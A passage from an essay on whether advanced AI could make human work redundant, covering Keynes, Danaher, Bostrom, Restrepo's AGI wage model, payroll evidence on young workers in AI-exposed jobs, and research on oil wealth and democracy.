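Skidelsky gives five reasons why this did not happen. Wars and population growth, which Keynes had allowed for, recreate scarcity just as people are escaping it. People also want things because others have them, and advertisers now encourage this all day. Jobs give people an identity, so many would resist losing theirs even with compensation. Finally, nothing ensures that everyone shares in the gains from efficiency. Some people have cut their hours because they can afford to, while others work longer than they want to keep what they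 have. He had stressed this last reason in *Labor's Paradise Lost*, written for Project Syndicate, where he argued that the well-off had taken most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, when hours stopped falling.

He is a little unfair to say that Keynes ignored relative wants, since Keynes named them and admitted they might be insatiable. But Keynes wrongly expected them to matter less as people grew richer. In Bostrom's example, two billionaires each want the world's longest yacht. If one owns a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, no amount of economic growth will satisfy both.

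Bostrom points out that in a fully automated economy, even people with insatiable wants would stop working for money, because nobody would pay for their labour. Distribution would then matter even more than it does now, since people could no longer raise their incomes by working longer hours.

### Danaher's case against work

John Danaher, who teaches law in Galway, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten human obsolescence in the workplace. In FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he explains that by obsolescence he means that what people do will matter less, not that people will die out.

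Danaher defines work as what people do for pay or in the hope of pay. He accepts that many people enjoy their jobs, but in a related chapter, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), he objects to the institutions around those jobs. He argues that employers have arbitrary power over workers, jobs are becoming less secure, rewards are very unequal, and work takes over people's time and thoughts even at home. He thinks technology is making all of this worse.

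He describes bad work as a collective action problem, in which each person acts sensibly and nearly everyone ends up worse off. For example, an employee who answers emails at ten at night improves her chance of promotion. Once her colleagues do the same, they all lose their evenings and nobody has an advantage, but anyone who stops alone will fall behind.

A law against late emails might solve that problem, and unions or regulators could deal with some of the others. Danaher acknowledges that people who doubt life would be better without work will naturally prefer to reform work. His case for abolishing it therefore rests on the claim that people without jobs could pursue their own idea of a good life, and would do better than they do even in good jobs.

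This leads to what he calls a paradox. Machines capable of ending paid work would probably also take over scientific discovery and much of the relief of suffering, the sort of things people might have hoped to do with their free time. He considers a "Cyborg Utopia", in which people merge with machines to keep up with them. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects it because it would make people too dependent on technology and still leave them with a life of work.

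Danaher prefers a "Virtual Utopia", in which people leave the useful tasks to machines and spend their lives on family, friends and games. Following the philosopher Bernard Suits, he defines a game as having an arbitrary goal, rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and players who accept those rules willingly. He adds that the result must be trivial, so that winning does not feed anyone or add to human knowledge. But the players' skills, friendships and disappointments are real.

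A craft can be a game in this sense. A blacksmith who forges a sword by hand is almost playing one already, because a machine could make the sword more easily. If she did not have to sell it, she could make it as well as she knew how, not just as well as a customer would pay for. Danaher thinks this dedication, which the need for money tends to spoil, is one of the best things in human life.

Danaher also defends people who would prefer to do nothing. An idle person who does not have to please an employer or a client may live more by her own choices than a busy person does. He adds that people in basic income experiments have not generally become idle, though he admits that nobody can yet run such an experiment in a fully automated society.

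Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter (2023), in *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life*, agree that people can live well without paid work but object to Danaher's utopia. They find it too vague, because his "virtual" worlds include ordinary games that need no computers. If he means computer simulations, they argue, his utopia would damage the environment, make relationships depend on technology and separate people further from nature. They prefer *buen vivir* ("good living"), an ideal with roots in Latin American indigenous cultures that centres on harmony with one's community and with nature. Their objections are serious if people would spend their lives in headsets. Danaher can answer most of them by pointing to games played in person, such as village football, although a utopia of such games would look much like an ordinary long holiday.

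### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) considers an extreme case of the problem of free time. He asks what would be worth doing if people developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well. His answer depends on distinguishing shallow from deep redundancy.

In shallow redundancy, people have no jobs because machines do everything better, faster and more cheaply. Calum Chace, in his review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, notes some possible exceptions, such as work for customers who want a conscious being to serve them. Bostrom thinks people could live well in this condition if they developed a culture of leisure. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, this culture would encourage hobbies, conversation, sport, spirituality and the arts. Schools would have to change completely, since they would be preparing children to enjoy life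 rather than to be useful.

Deep redundancy makes almost all effort unnecessary, including the effort people put into leisure. Suppose a retired bus driver swims every morning. In shallow redundancy, she still has to swim to stay fit. In deep redundancy, tiny robots condition her body while she sleeps, and a brain treatment can give her the pleasant tiredness that follows a swim. She no longer has practical reasons to swim, but she may still do it because she loves it or because her friends at the pool expect her.

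Even raising a child might not remain a secure source of purpose, because Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI might be a perfect substitute for a parent. In a passage quoted in Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, he writes that you might then be "slightly harming your child" whenever you did the parenting yourself. If parents still raised their children, doing so would take up only a small part of a greatly lengthened life.

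The example assumes that what a child gets from a parent does not depend on who provides it. A father who reads his daughter a bedtime story gives her his own attention, which no machine can give her. But he probably also thought he was teaching her to read and helping her sleep, and an AI might do both better. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* argues more generally that activities people value for their own sake often owe much of their appeal to being useful. The father would still have a reason to read to her, but fewer reasons than before.

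Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, the hard shell that gives its soft body a shape. He wonders whether people who no longer had to pay rent or brush their teeth would become contented "pleasure blobs".

### What could replace usefulness

Bostrom takes pleasure more seriously than most philosophers do, and suspects that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could sample the pleasures advanced technology would offer. He would combine it with richer experiences, such as contemplating beauty or scientific truths that present human minds cannot grasp.

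Neither gives anyone something to do, so he adds "artificial purpose". A golfer could carry the ball to each hole and drop it in, but she has chosen the goal of getting it there with a club. People could likewise adopt goals that rule out help from machines. Climbing Everest is already such a goal, because a climber who took a helicopter to the top would not have achieved what she set out to do.

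Other purposes come from relationships and traditions, in what Bostrom calls "sociocultural entanglement". A handmade gift can express affection that a better one from a machine cannot. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the example of a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which a robot could not do for them even if it tended her grave.

The same review finds some of Bostrom's other suggestions gimmicky. In one, a person arranges to be sad unless somebody else climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to help. A less contrived version would be playing for a team the player's town cares about. The review also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years' time, there would be little point in holding the competition.

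Technology could stop people from feeling bored, but their lives might still be boring. Bostrom cites Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a man called Peer has rewired his brain to delight in making table legs. He fills a warehouse with them and is never bored. Most people would still not want his life, which suggests that they want more from an activity than satisfaction.

### Who would pay for it

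Danaher and Bostrom mostly assume that people would share in the wealth machines produced. Danaher calls replacing lost wages theoretically easy, "though perhaps practically difficult", and relies on a basic income or something like it. The assumption matters because, as Benanav argues in *Automation and the Future of Work*, the dream of freedom from toil may become a nightmare where most people have to work to live.

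Defenders of a life without necessary work could reply that whether it would be good is a separate question from whether people will get it. This is a fair answer for Bostrom, who says that his book is not trying to sell utopia. It is less convincing for Danaher, who wants to speed up automation. If machines replace workers before their income is secure, people will have to ask for that income after losing the power to strike, and they may not have enough political power left to insist. Danaher also argues that automation may create a surplus population whatever anyone wants, and that these people will need an idea of a good life. That argument supports preparing for the end of work, but it doesn't support speeding up automation.

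Keynes's fifteen-hour week would be safer in this respect, because everyone who worked fifteen hours could still refuse to work. But it would depend on sharing out the work. If the economy needed only fifteen hours a week from each person who now works forty, employers could keep three-eighths of them on full time and dismiss the rest. Employers might well prefer this, because they would have fewer people to train. Total leisure would be the same, but most of the people who had it would be unemployed.

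### Whether a chosen obstacle is enough

A lifeboat crew and a racing crew might face the same waves with the same skill, but somebody drowns if the lifeboat crew fails, while the racing crew just loses a race. Many people would say that this makes the lifeboat crew's work more worth doing, and that a life made up entirely of races would lack something.

Danaher replies that there are many human goods and no clear ranking among them, and that people who pursue great causes often neglect their friends and families. He also argues that people may have a duty to step aside. If self-driving cars were safer, he says, it would be wrong to insist on driving. By the same reasoning, if a robot lifeboat saved more people, a human crew that insisted on going out would be risking other people's lives for its own sense of purpose. This is a strong argument for sending the robot, but it does not show that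 the crew loses nothing by staying ashore, since people can have a duty to give up something valuable.

He also points to amateurs who play every week because they love their sport. They are good evidence that a game can absorb people even when it brings them no money or fame. But most of them presumably have jobs or families that need them the rest of the week, so we can't tell from them whether games could fill a whole life.

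Bostrom concedes that deep utopia would lack something required by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, under which a meaningful life must produce something of value in the world. He asks why it should not be enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people would have better opportunities to do than they have now. Hammerton finds this plausible but incomplete, because Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure and beauty against a loss of meaning.

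Real danger could make a chosen obstacle more like an unchosen one. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the machines would not rescue anyone, so a climber who fell into a crevasse could die there. Astral Codex Ten's review asks what should happen if she changed her mind while dying and called for help. Somebody would have to decide whether such zones should be legal and whether she could waive her right to rescue in advance. The review suggests that politics might therefore remain a source of meaning after most other problems had disappeared. Deciding such questions would give people a purpose that nobody had invented for them, but only if their decisions still affected what happened.

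## What happens to pay and jobs when machines can do the work

All four views rest on assumptions about what employers would pay for an hour of a person's time once a machine could do the same work. Suppose a bookkeeper takes an hour to check a set of accounts and an AI system takes six minutes. If the system costs $50 an hour to run, each check costs $5, so no employer who can use it will keep paying her more than $5 an hour for this work. If the running cost falls to $5 an hour, the most she can earn for this work is 50 cents an hour.

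### Why scarce compute protects wages

Economists often answer fears about machines with the principle of comparative advantage, which Ricardo applied to trade between countries. Even if one country makes everything more efficiently than another, both gain when each specializes in the goods it gives up least to make. The same should be true of people and machines, because an AI system that spends an hour on accounts cannot spend that hour designing drugs.

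An AI system might check ten sets of accounts in the hour a bookkeeper takes to check one. If a drug company will pay $500 for an hour of the system's time, an accountancy firm has to pay as much, which comes to $50 per set. The bookkeeper can then charge up to $50 an hour. She can compete with the faster system because compute is scarce and other buyers have more valuable uses for it.

Now suppose companies build so many data centres that the drug company has all the machine time it can use. The price of an hour drops towards the cost of the chips and electricity, say $5, and the most the bookkeeper can earn drops to 50 cents. She has lost almost all her earning power at this job, though the machine is no better at accounts than before. Comparative advantage still guarantees some wage at which it makes sense to hire her, but that wage may be too low to live on. In a country with a minimum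 wage, paying her so little would probably be illegal, and she would have no job.

A wage of 50 cents would matter less if everything she bought also became a hundred times cheaper. Whether prices would fall that far depends on the whole economy.

### Restrepo's economy with AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist and Acemoglu's co-author on the theory of new tasks, models an economy in which AGI exists and compute is plentiful. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute earn what they add to output, and that doubling both people and compute doubles output.

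Compute here includes the energy and machinery needed for physical work. Restrepo also thinks that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if you could have a system that matched the best therapists, knew you perfectly and never got tired. The compute needed to replace the therapist might be enormous, but it would be finite.

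The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, meaning that output can grow forever only if the amount of this work also grows forever or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level, without becoming extremely expensive, while the economy keeps growing. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, disagree about whether "bottleneck" is a good name, since many people use it for a step that AI cannot yet do.

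Restrepo reaches five conclusions about the long run:

1. Compute takes on all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If only people produced energy, the rest of the economy would grow until energy was so expensive that it paid to use compute to make more.
2. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, because so many of them are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using compute instead.
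3. Output becomes the sum of what compute and people produce separately, and it grows as fast as compute does.
4. A worker earns no more than the value of the compute that could replace her. In supplementary work that only people do, she earns less.
5. The labour share falls towards zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of compute.

Restrepo argues that the first conclusion is compatible with comparative advantage, because a large enough trading partner does not have to specialise. Machines could therefore do the essential jobs too, although comparative advantage might lead one to expect people to specialise in one of them. For example, a small island might live by selling fish to a continent that also catches its own, so the price of fish on the continent determines what the islanders earn.

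### The same wage, a smaller share

If all work is bottleneck work and everyone is equally skilled, long-run output in the model is *A*(*Q* + *L*), where *A* is what one worker produces, *L* is the number of workers, and *Q* is the amount of compute, measured by how many workers it could replace. Suppose there are 100 workers and *A* is $50,000 a year.

| Compute, in worker equivalents | Total output | Each worker's wage | Labour share | Fall in output if half the workers stop |
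|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

The workers earn $5 million between them throughout. The owners of compute earn $5 million at first and $495 million at the end.

Wages hold up in this example because an extra unit of compute can always do something worth $50,000. The bookkeeper's wage collapsed because the drug company ran out of uses for machine time and nobody else had an equally valuable use for it. In Restrepo's economy, the value of compute falls as it becomes less scarce, but it levels off at *A*. Her pay in dollars might still drop to 50 cents, but the prices of the things machines make would drop too. She would be worse off if AI improved only at accounting, because replacing her would then take less compute.

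The last column explains Restrepo's title. He writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". He also says that AGI makes labour replicable rather than redundant, because people still save some compute by working. But if an economy would lose only 1 per cent of its output without any workers, it hardly needs them, even if they are all well paid.

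That economy may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Computing capacity would therefore have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match 8 billion brains, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. This is only a rough guide, since a program may need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

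### Whether average pay would rise

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before it. Suppose a representative tenth of the workforce could move to a zone without AGI and produce $40,000 each by the old methods. In a competitive economy, they would stay only if they earned at least that much on average. The zone doesn't have to exist, because the possibility of leaving is enough to keep their average pay from falling below $40,000.

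The guarantee covers only the average. If half the workforce earned $60,000 before AGI and the other half earned $20,000, the average was $40,000. If everyone earns $45,000 afterwards, the average has risen, but the better-paid half have lost a quarter of their income.

Pay could rise much further if AI also did scientific research. In Restrepo's extended model, better technology makes both people and compute more productive. Suppose compute grows by 20 per cent a year, and each 1 per cent advance in technology makes further progress 2 per cent harder. By his formulas, technology and wages would then both grow by 10 per cent a year. Output would grow by 30 per cent, so labour's share of income would still shrink towards zero.

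### Land, energy and other doubts

Restrepo's guarantee depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. Suppose a farmer in the zone without AGI grows $40,000 worth of food a year on land that costs $10,000 to rent, leaving her $30,000. If companies that want the land for data centres and solar panels bid the rent up to $35,000, she keeps only $5,000. Employers outside the zone can then hire her for little more than $5,000. Benzell makes the same objection about wood, which a powerful AI might use up before people could get any.

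Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if land or energy is scarce, but he expects AI to help people produce more of both. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own land just as they own their labour. In the example, the farmer and her landlord together receive $40,000 both before and after, but that does little to help a farmer who owns no land.

In *Discussion*, a formal response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares an economy with no automation to one with complete automation, but today's economy is somewhere in between. People who left today's economy would need a share of its machines to earn the same wages, and the owners might prefer to use those machines elsewhere. Thompson and colleagues also point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert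 part of a job. For example, once a satnav can give directions, a driver who spent years memorising the streets has to compete with anyone who can drive.

The discussants also question the definition of AGI, arguing that compute could hardly replace athletes because spectators value human struggle. But this exception would not preserve labour's share of income, since output can keep rising once machines do enough kinds of work, even if they don't do every kind. The discussants also object to the assumption that doubling people and compute doubles output, because rare minerals could run short. Richer people also spend a larger share of their money on services such as health care, education and entertainment, which could help workers if customers wanted people to provide them.

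Their last doubt is about the supply of compute. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8 per cent a year in 2008–2013. They also cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, so AI could become cheaper even if chips improve slowly.

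Benzell and Fradkin try to put odds on the model's predictions for a century after AGI. Benzell gives a better than 90 per cent chance that the labour share will fall a long way, from about 60 per cent today to perhaps 5 to 20 per cent. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it will be practically zero, partly because some services require a person by definition, such as a Jewish ceremony in which a father pays five silver pieces to a member of the priestly family. He puts the chance that average real wages will be higher than today at about 70 per cent. His figures are guesses, but they show an economist can expect labour to become marginal without expecting most workers to become poor.

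### A gradual or a sudden fall

Workers who would be well paid in the long run could still lose a great deal during the transition. Suppose a court interpreter earns $80 an hour, and the only program that can replace her costs $200 an hour to run. As companies build more data centres, that cost falls. Once it reaches $80, her pay gradually falls with it, so she has some warning. Restrepo calls this a compute-binding transition, because only a shortage of compute delays automation.

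In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful but nobody has yet written a program that can do a particular job. Until somebody does, a worker earning $80 an hour in that job may do unusually well, because her skill is still scarce while everything else is getting cheaper to produce. If somebody then releases a program that does the job for $6 an hour, her pay falls to $6 almost at once, unless she can move to other work that machines cannot do.

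Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, sees something similar in data centre construction, where workers earn about 32 per cent more than on other building sites. But the work on those other sites is just as hard to automate, so the extra pay probably reflects the rush to build data centres more than the limits of AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In Restrepo's model, wages adjust until everyone has work, but American payroll records show that some people have found it harder to get jobs while pay has changed little. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into fifths by how far language models could do their tasks.

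They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it grew by about 4 per cent.

But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed fifths of jobs, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

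Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, much as Drago and Laine predicted for entry-level jobs. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mainly asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly used it to help with their own work. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, though the figures exclude bonuses, overtime and shares.

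Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their results give reason for caution. When they compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the difference in young people's employment halves, from 18 to 9 per cent, once they allow for how many graduates each occupation employs. Something other than AI could have hurt graduates' employment, for example if the pandemic left them less well prepared. But AI could also have affected graduates more, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge found in textbooks.

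The timing is also ambiguous. Young workers in exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, then fell back by about 30 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed jobs. About 13 of those points only reversed the early gain. The other 17 came after November 2022, and the decline was still going on in mid-2026.

The firms in the sample may not be typical either. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of about 2 per cent between 2022 and 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, while the ADP data show a gap of 13 per cent for the same period. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 21 per cent in the survey and 23 per cent at ADP's firms. The evidence of a problem is therefore better for young office workers than for young workers in general.

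### The case for blaming remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers may have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home. A manager who rarely sees a trainee finds it harder to supervise and teach her, and may prefer to hire somebody who already knows the work.

They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers. The fall was about 5 percentage points between occupations one standard deviation below the average on each measure and those one above. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply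 and often disappeared. Firms and regions whose advertisements had offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring away from juniors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using ADP payroll data, get a different result. Allowing for remote work reduces their 18 per cent difference only to 15 per cent. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements rather than payrolls. They also defined junior workers partly by the post they held, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age.

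In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming favours remote work as the explanation for the relative decline in junior hiring, because the decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. This is good evidence that something other than ChatGPT started the decline, but AI could still have prolonged it. As Deming's title suggests, the two may be connected. Remote work split office jobs into tasks that people could do separately on a screen, which also made them easier to give to a machine.

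The cause matters for redundancy. If remote work is to blame, firms still need young people but have not learned to train them at a distance, and better management could fix that. If AI is to blame, firms may permanently need fewer beginners. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects from AI, and their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

### Graduates looking for work

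Recent American graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). The figures also put 42 per cent in underemployment, meaning they had jobs that do not usually require a degree. These figures alone cannot show whether AI was responsible, because graduates also struggle when firms of every kind are hiring less.

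The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment had risen over three years among young people without degrees as well as young graduates. Since the jobs of those without degrees are much less exposed to AI, the institute thinks AI is probably not the main cause. It also found that 85 per cent of young graduates worked in occupations that had grown strongly. These findings are a good argument against blaming AI for the whole rise, but a general slowdown could hide a smaller effect of AI on particular jobs.

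Two other analyses link young workers' difficulties to remote work rather than AI. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the New York Fed found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people could do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but he found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

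*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) compares graduates by subject rather than by occupation. It measures each subject's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates took before the technology spread. Graduates who cannot find exposed jobs may take other ones and drop out of the figures for the exposed occupations. Grouping by subject avoids this problem, because a computer science graduate who ends up working in a café still counts as a computer science graduate.

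### Why the labour share can mislead

Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. Suppose a worker produces $50 of output an hour and receives 60 per cent of it, or $30. If new machines raise her output to $60 and her share falls to 55 per cent, she earns $33. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates and compares the direct loss from a smaller share and the gain from higher output, country by country.

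In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI's effect on wages and the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily AI can replace people. More AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1. It lowers wages only above a higher threshold, which is 3 if buildings and other ordinary capital earn a third of all income. Between 1 and 3, wages rise but the labour share falls. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software, at which more AI would raise the labour share, but that estimate covers only one industry.

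A fall from 60 to 55 per cent could happen because machines had made workers more productive, or because a few profitable companies had grown, so it would not show that people were becoming redundant. A fall to 20 per cent would be much harder to explain without machines replacing people across most of the economy.

### What redundancy would look like in the data

Redundancy and ordinary change can look alike for the first few years, because both begin with people losing work to machines, but they should look different later.

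| What to measure | Ordinary change | Growing redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Young people shut out of exposed jobs | Most catch up in other work | They stay behind, and older workers begin to lose ground too |
| New occupations | People fill most of the jobs | Machines do most of the work from the start |
| Pay in jobs that AI can do | It depends mainly on demand for the work | It follows the cost of the compute that could replace the worker |
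| Labour share | It may fall but then settles | It keeps falling as output grows |
| Strikes | Output falls sharply | Output hardly falls |

Pay would be the most direct test of Restrepo's model. If the cost of running a bookkeeping program halved, and bookkeepers' pay then fell by about half relative to the price of other goods, employers would be valuing bookkeepers by the cost of the compute they saved. So far, base pay in the ADP data has hardly moved with exposure to AI, though wages are often slow to fall, and the young people whom firms did not hire have no wages to measure.

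Researchers could test whether firms still need their workers by comparing how much output firms lost in strikes of similar size before and after they adopted AI. They would need to follow the firms for months, because a firm can sell goods it has in stock for a week, and any machine may eventually need repairs.

Evidence that people are still needed may also come late. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. It traces American employment since 1978 through successive groups of new firms. Each group keeps about 80 per cent of the jobs it starts with. A study that follows the same firms from 2021 misses jobs at companies founded later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave their sample, but ADP's data include few very small firms, where many new jobs might first appear.

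It may therefore take until the early 2030s to tell what happened to the young people in the ADP data. A 24-year-old whom no accountancy firm would hire in 2026 will be 29 in 2031. If she and others like her have by then found work that pays about as well, the change will have been hard but ordinary. If they are still behind, and the next group of 24-year-olds is further behind in more kinds of work, remote work and the pandemic will be much less convincing explanations.

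## Whether people keep political power when the state does not need them

If the young people in the ADP data never catch up, they will still have their votes. How much those votes would protect them depends partly on why people have the vote. One common explanation is that rulers conceded political rights largely because they needed people's taxes, labour and military service. Harari's fear of irrelevance and *The Intelligence Curse* both rely on this explanation.

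People may keep their rights for different reasons than they won them. For example, a union may win a pension scheme by threatening to strike, and the scheme can outlast the union because a court will enforce it. So even with good evidence that people won the vote because states needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, we would not know whether they would keep it once states stopped needing them.

No state has yet managed without its people altogether, but some have managed largely without their taxes.

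### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state gets much of its income from foreigners who pay for something it controls, usually oil, and only a few of its people do the work that earns the money. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya have at times received more than half of their government revenue this way. Historians trace the demand for representation in early modern England and France to kings' attempts to raise taxes. Scholars of the Middle East drew on this history to argue that a government that hardly taxes its people will face fewer demands from them, which is the political form of the resource curse.

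The political scientist Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and asked whether a state's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, helped predict its score five years later. He controlled for the state's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it was one of the rich Western countries.

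Oil did help to predict the score. A state as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose 1.5 points from oil alone. The effect was largest in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year found a field producing $10 billion of oil annually, its score would fall by 0.93 points. If the average income were $8,000, the score would fall by 0.16 points.

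Exports of food and other crops did not have the same harmful effect. Farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly, so the government of a farming country still depends on its farmers. This fits the idea that people have more say when rulers need them, although Ross's figures cannot show that this dependence was the reason.

Ross also tested several explanations for the link. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and controlling for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. The effect of taxes faded within two or three years, which suggests that people object to a new tax quickly or not at all. Oil states spent more on their armed forces but did not employ more soldiers. Ross called these results suggestive because the data were incomplete.

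A bigger weakness is that Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in far more than oil. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times, which controls for any lasting differences between countries.

### Is the curse real?

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, addressed that weakness by assembling data going back to 1800 and comparing each country with itself over time. They found no resource curse. By their count, 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had benefited politically or been unaffected, and at most eight had suffered.

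Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Before 1918 no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year, and in 1949 only four did. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it.

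Andersen and Ross also objected to the count of 53 countries. Most of the world became more democratic over the period, so an oil state could improve and still fall behind. Finding the effect of oil requires comparing oil states with other countries, and the oil states made much less progress.

On this account, oil revenue began to protect rulers when their governments, rather than foreign companies, collected it. A government whose citizens had lost their jobs to AI would therefore resemble an oil state only if it could collect a large share of the income from AI. The public fund that Sanders proposes would be one way to do this.

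Most of these studies measured how much oil a country produced, although the theory is about how much money its government received. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014) tested the theory directly in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, using better records of government revenue. More non-tax revenue consistently went with less democracy, but the evidence that more taxation led to more democracy was mixed. Income from oil may therefore help a dictator survive, but a dictator who taxes people heavily may not have to give them a say. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who found that harsh taxes in the region had provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy.

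The decline of a country's oil production is the closest historical case of a state coming to need its people again. Andersen, Hamang and Ross studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022). Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the general trend among these countries, and by about 13 points where the peak came after 1980. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive, but the oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

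Other researchers doubt there is any general rule. In *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, Brooks and Kurtz say that the field is perhaps further from a consensus than it was a decade or more earlier. According to work by Thad Dunning described in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Latin American countries with oil have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that Guyana's huge new oil discoveries have not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

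Some of the research that Prichard and colleagues review finds that oil prolongs dictatorships but has little effect on democracies, which may explain part of the disagreement. If this is right, it offers limited reassurance to people who already have the vote, because an oil state still needs teachers, nurses and police officers, and its rulers know that the price of oil may collapse. A state with capable enough machines might need none of these workers, and its income would not run out as oil does.

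### Soldiers, votes and taxes

People have often won the vote during or just after a war. In 1918 Britain gave it to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was still conscripting men too young to vote. But women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without a war, and Black Americans fought in both world wars while much of the South kept them from voting. Military service has helped some people gain political rights, but it has been neither necessary nor sufficient.

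Mass armies are more clearly linked to taxes on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mobilising for mass warfare led people to demand higher taxes on the wealthy, to share the burden more fairly. Families with sons at the front could reasonably expect munitions owners to make sacrifices too.

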